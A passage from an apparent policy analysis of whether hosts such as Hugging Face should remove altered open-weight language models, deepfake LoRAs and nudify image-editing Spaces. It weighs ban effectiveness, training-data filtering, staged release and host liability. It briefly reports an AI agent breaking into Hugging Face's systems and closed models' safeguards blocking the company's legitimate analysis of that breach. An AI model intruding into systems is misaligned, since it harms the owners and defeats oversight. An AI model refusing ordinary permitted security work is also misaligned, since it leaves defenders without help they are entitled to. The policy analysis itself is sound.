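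The largest count in the table is also the oldest, so the table is not evidence of a trend. Comparisons within a source are more useful. WYSU reported that the number of models altered by the common method had grown tenfold since 2024, from about 600. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original altered models a month until November 2025, when a new program automated most of the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. At the higher rate, people could replace all 3,471 originals in just over ten months. But 10a Labs used a language model to classify the repositories and did not check its accuracy by hand.

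#### Do the copies make removal pointless?

10a Labs concludes that removing an original does little, because other users have repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times. But one account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. The other originals average fewer than two copies, and some probably have none.

Nearly all of these copies are on Hugging Face, as are the originals, so the site could delete an original and its copies together. Civitai, by contrast, could not delete the LoRAs that volunteers had moved to Hugging Face. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Removing those accounts would affect far more files than removing three of the original developers, 61% of whom had published only one altered model.

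The account with the second-largest number of compressed copies, 936 or about 11% of the total, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says that the account's models persist as copies elsewhere but does not report how many it found. The removal would have made little difference if other accounts had already compressed all the same models, but could have cut the compressed supply by up to 11% if none had. A new search for those 936 models would show how much the removal reduced the supply.

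Sokhansanj found that downloads are also concentrated, with the top 5% of providers accounting for more than 60% of them. A host could therefore affect most users by acting against a few accounts, although those users could then move to the remaining accounts.

10a Labs also counted 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend altered language models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New projects became much more common from mid-2025, several months before the surge in altered models. The increase coincided with improvements to a model registry that lets people install a model with one command. Of the projects, 43% mentioned that registry and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. Growing interest in AI could also explain the timing, but the pattern suggests that developers care more about how easily they can install a model than about how many exist. A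 ban that makes installation harder might therefore reduce use even if every model remains available somewhere.

### How release choices affected image and video models

*Video Deepfake Abuse* examines whether a developer's decisions before release affect how people later use a model. It begins with two image generators from 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April as a closed service. It had filtered sexual images from the training data, and it blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names. In August, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0, which was trained on web images that included pornography. Some people got sexual images out of DALL-E 2, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone used it to make fakes of real people on a large scale. Many of the tools used for that are based on Stable Diffusion 1.x.

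DALL-E 2 was both filtered and closed, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects. Later versions of Stable Diffusion are a better test of filtering, because all of them had open weights. The table shows how many sexual models and how many other models Civitai hosted for each version. The numbers of other models are estimates from the published ratios.

| Version | First release | Training data | Sexual models | Other models | Sexual models per other model |
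|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August 2022 | Little filtering | 37,075 | About 75,700 | 0.49 |
| 2.x | November 2022 | Developer filtered out adult images | 186 | About 930 | 0.20 |
| XL | July 2023 | Developer did not report any filtering | 19,015 | About 27,600 | 0.69 |

There were 99.5% fewer sexual models based on version 2.x than on 1.x, but there were also almost 99% fewer other models, because hardly anyone adapted version 2.x for any purpose. The ratio of sexual models to other models is a fairer measure of filtering, and it fell by about 59%.

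Filtering may have caused some of the general decline as well. Users complained on Reddit that version 2.0 was bad at nudity, but also at celebrities and artists' styles. Many could keep using 1.x, so the filtered release may have stopped few people from making sexual images. The effect might have been bigger if Stability AI had also filtered the later XL version. Anyone who wanted sexual images would then have had to use an ageing model or put more work into adapting a new one.

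The researchers found a similar concentration among video generators. They chose ten popular open model families in October 2025 and searched six Reddit forums for their names, three of them devoted to sexual content. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 16% of the results in the general forums and 40% in the sexual ones. Stable Video Diffusion accounted for 46% in the sexual forums, but only 8% of the sexual models on Civitai and in an archive of Civitai's models. Its Reddit figure may be too high, perhaps because its name resembles that of the much better-known image model, Stable Diffusion. The searches also covered all sexual content, most of which may not depict real people.

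Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate material from Wan's training data but gave no details, so its claim is weak evidence of protection. None of the ten developers' reports mentioned training the model to resist sexual misuse or releasing it in stages. The developers may not have taken these steps, or they may have taken them without reporting them.

### Nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face

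Hugging Face also hosts more than a million "Spaces", web pages where visitors can run a model without installing it. In June 2026, the research group AI Forensics took the models behind nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces and asked each to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*). Seven did so after one simple request, without any attempt to get around a safeguard.

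The group then used a language model to check the code of popular Spaces for safeguards that developers had added. Only 3% of the Spaces checked the finished images, and none checked the requests. This review could have missed protections built into the models, but the test of the nine models suggests that these were often absent.

To find out what edits people wanted, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but always returned an error message. It collected 1,081 different requests in a week, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture, and 6.7% (about 53) targeted a minor.

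Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. But it could also be too high. Someone who received an error might have tried again in different words, which would count as a new request, and people seeking nude images may have been more persistent than people who wanted to remove a background. They deliberately kept no information about users, so they could not count how many people made the requests.

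Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of the requests, so most targets were not celebrities, which was also true of 4chan's Adult Requests board. Some of the pictures may themselves have been AI-generated.

A Space, like a nudify website, is easier to control than a download. Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers use, but said it could not technically filter requests or scan images across the whole site. In a letter of 30 July, published by the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company to explain these limits. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the police and the media regulator.

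In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make such images. According to its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the prototype identified Spaces that could. Testing each Space once takes much less work than scanning every image, so Hugging Face could be able to run these tests even if it is right about general scanning. It would have to repeat them, because a developer could change a Space after it passes, as some app developers did after Apple's review.

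### How open weights differ from earlier tools

The earlier cases are useful guides only where open-weight models share the features that made those bans succeed or fail.

| | LoRA of a real person | Face-swapping program | Altered language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size | Small | Small, apart from trained models | A few gigabytes to hundreds |
| Hardware | A good graphics card | A good graphics card for training | From a laptop to several server cards |
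| Need for updates | Low while people use its base model | High | Low |
| Main hosts | A few model-sharing sites | GitHub | Hugging Face and a few registries |
| Replacement | Someone can train another in minutes or hours | A better program may take years | A better base model may appear within months |
| Telling harmful from lawful versions | Fairly easy if the name is honest | Hard | Very hard |

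A model's size in gigabytes is roughly its number of parameters, in billions, times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 4 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits. About 41% of the altered models that 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so people can share and store them almost as easily as a film. A model with 700 billion parameters would take up 350 gigabytes even at 4 bits. Few people could run it at home, so most users would depend on a company that rents out computers.

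Controlling access to hardware is therefore more promising for the largest models than for small ones. Google's Colab ban was an early attempt at this, though it covered only Google's own service. As models improve, smaller ones may become able to do what only large ones can do now.

A ban has time to work against a tool that needs updates. Face-swapping programs need maintainers and Cobalt Strike needs a server, but model weights do not degrade over time. The software that runs them has many lawful users, who will keep it working for altered models too.

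Removing a model has a shorter effect when new models quickly replace it. If a host bans every altered version of one model, people can alter the next one. WYSU cites an estimate by the International AI Safety Report that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. To stay effective, a ban on today's models would therefore also have to cover their successors.

A host often cannot recognise a harmful version of a language model, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. Hawkins and colleagues could find LoRAs of real people from their names and tags, and a host can ban them all without judging how each downloader will use them. But a language model that no longer refuses to write attack code may be useful to a criminal, a security researcher or someone who merely dislikes refusals, and all three would download the same file.

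Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to break into systems or produce malicious code. In early October 2026, it removed an altered model that its developer openly marketed for cyberattacks. But Stokel-Walker found that other models with similar descriptions, including some by the same developer, were still available in November. The company did not explain the difference. If it judges models mainly by their descriptions, its policy has the same loophole as GitHub's rule on deepfake code.

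### When a partial ban is worth having

In the earlier example, a host carried 80% of the traffic to a tool, and 70% of its users found another source after a ban, so the ban reduced new users by 24%. How much that reduction helps depends on how the tool causes harm.

If many casual users each harm a few people, the reduction is valuable even though the tool survives. Suppose 10,000 people a year would each use a nudify model against two victims. A 24% drop in users would mean 4,800 fewer victims, if those the ban stopped would have made as many images as the others. *Video Deepfake Abuse* makes a similar argument against the view that it is too late to act, and adds that many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. A broken link is most likely to stop users like these.

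The calculation changes if a single user can cause a disaster. Suppose five people want a model for an attack, any one of them would succeed with it, and the ban has a 24% chance of stopping each. The chance that it stops all five is 0.24^5, or about 0.08%. Determined people are more likely than others to find a copy, so the true figure would probably be lower.

Most would-be attackers fail even with good tools. If 100 people obtain a model and each has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 9.5%. If a ban stops 24 of them, the chance falls to 7.3%, almost a quarter lower. A partial ban could therefore reduce the risk of a rare disaster, but only if it stops capable people as often as incapable ones. If the 24 people it stops had no chance of succeeding anyway, the risk hardly changes.

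Cyberattacks fall between these cases because one person can make a model try many times. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found the open-weight model GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would have a 72% chance of producing at least one working exploit (1 − 0.88^10). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that fails on a flaw once may fail on it every time, but repetition still makes the number of users a poor guide to the number of attacks. Delay also helps more here because it leaves time for patches.

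Evidence about actual misuse of altered language models is still mostly anecdotal. WYSU mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research explosives and a cybercrime forum user who recommended altering a model for phone scams.

### What developers can do before release

One big advantage of filtering training data over removing a model later is that every copy of the model has the same gap in its knowledge. WYSU reports early research in which filtering out material on biological weapons reduced how often a model gave harmful answers. Filtering could be especially useful where one determined user is enough to cause harm, since finding another copy of the same model would not help that user.

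Filtering training data gives incomplete protection, because users can train a model further on what its developer left out. That takes data and skill, which casual users often lack. Filtering can also make a model worse for lawful users, including adults who make sexual images with consent. It protects people mainly if other leading developers also filter. Otherwise, users may choose good unfiltered models instead, as happened with Stable Diffusion 2.x.

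A developer can also train a finished model to forget a skill. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites a method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of further training on sexual images, while the model could still learn from harmless ones. Most such methods are easier to undo. None of the ten video developers reported testing a model after someone had retrained it for sexual content, so it is hard to know how well their safeguards would withstand ordinary misuse.

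Staged release gives a developer time to find such problems. The developer can first offer the model through its own service, watch how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. This costs more than publishing immediately, and universities and small companies may not be able to afford it.

Giving the weights to selected people is riskier, because a single leak can defeat the restriction. If 1,000 people receive a model and each independently leaks it with a probability of 0.5%, the chance of at least one leak is more than 99%, compared with about 10% for 20 people. These figures are illustrative, but they help explain why LLaMA's restrictions failed so quickly. A small group of researchers might have kept the weights private. Gating a model that many people already have, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan, can only make further downloads less convenient.

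### What hosts and other companies can do

The shared list of hashes that Wang and colleagues recommend would work less well for language models than for LoRAs, because compressing a language model changes its hash. The list would need an entry for every compressed version, and 10a Labs found more than twice as many compressed copies as originals. Sites could instead share information about where each copy came from, since uploaders often name the original, but people who want to avoid a ban would stop naming it.

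A shared list would also spread mistakes. When Wang and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about 88% of the harmful labels their program had assigned were correct. If sites banned all 23,947 models the program found, they might wrongly remove roughly 2,800. A mistake on a shared list could remove a lawful model from every site that uses the list, instead of just one. Human review and a right of appeal would reduce this risk but slow the removals.

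Companies that run models for customers are in a better position because they can refuse to offer models made for sexual fakes and can check requests and images whenever someone uses a general model. A user who finds the weights elsewhere still needs suitable hardware and some skill to run them privately. Two such companies offered thousands of the harmful image models that Wang and colleagues found, so screening could remove a lot of convenient access.

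Screening can also block lawful work. It does not affect people who run models at home, so its value depends on how many users rely on hosted services. The requests to AI Forensics' Spaces suggest that many people who want fake nudes prefer a web page to installing a model, but those requests came only from people already using a web page. Nobody has measured how many would install a model themselves if every web page blocked their requests.

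#### Liability for hosts

Hosts may need a legal reason to act. In July 2025, Hugging Face removed some sexual models of celebrities after a journalist sent it a list, but it left others online and did not close the main uploaders' accounts, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. One model had been on the site for almost five months. *Video Deepfake Abuse* probably took its reported five-month delay from this figure, which is how long the model had been online, not how long Hugging Face took to answer a complaint.

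The effect of liability depends heavily on its terms. If a host is liable only for models it knows about, as under the new offence in England and Wales, it has less reason to look for them. If it is liable for every harmful upload, it has a reason to remove anything doubtful, including software that defenders need. Arkansas takes a middle course with developers. Its attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator used for deepfakes only if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards.

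A similar test for hosts could require them to answer complaints promptly, check popular tools and act against accounts that repeatedly upload banned models. A large company could afford this more easily than a volunteer site, so strict rules might strengthen the few hosts that already dominate. Strict rules might also push uploaders towards sites in countries that do not enforce them.

### The case for leaving models online

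Defenders of open release argue that a removal should be judged by how much risk the model adds beyond what people can already do. Kilcher challenged his critics to name a harm that GPT-4chan made possible but older, freely available models did not. The Gradient replied that a ready-made model saves work for people who could not train one themselves. This is a good reply if unskilled users cause much of the harm, but it is weaker for people who could easily have built the same model.

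The argument applies even more strongly to altered language models now that a program can automate most of the alteration. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WYSU that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can alter a model. If so, a moderately skilled user may need only a few minutes to replace a deleted copy. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, told Stokel-Walker that there is still a difference between criminals altering models themselves and a host distributing them to everyone. He is probably right about beginners, but the difference will shrink as the programs become easier to use.

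The developer of the best-known program for altering models is preparing to keep it available if hosts start removing altered models. He argues that restricting such models to powerful organisations would entrench their power. His preparations suggest that a ban announced in advance would lead to more copying, as Civitai's did.

A more practical reason for openness is its value for research and defence, since a company under attack cannot wait days for permission to use a suitable model. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company then used GLM, a Chinese open model. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, describes the switch as a direct result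 of the American models' restrictions.

This case is a much stronger argument for access to capable open models than for hosting models marketed for attacks. Closed providers could also approve security teams in advance. Less urgent research could go through a registration system like those for medical data, which a doctor and safety researcher suggested in a comment on GPT-4chan's page. Applicants would describe their project and sign an agreement. Registration would preserve much of the research value, but it would exclude some independent researchers and would not work for a model that had already leaked.

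Wrongful removals are another drawback. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that the company treated voice models of two political leaders differently. Uploaders can also provoke removals. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had filled the descriptions of 12 models with politically sensitive Chinese phrases, partly so that strict sites would delete unauthorised copies.

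These objections are weaker for a ban on a model built to undress people in images than for a ban on a general-purpose language model. A nudify model has few lawful uses that another image model could not serve, and its harm grows with the number of casual users. An altered language model has many more lawful uses, and removing it is least likely to stop the people most likely to cause a disaster with it. Hugging Face's dominance makes its useful removals more effective, but it also makes its mistakes more harmful, since a lawful project that loses its page there loses most of the people who might have found it.
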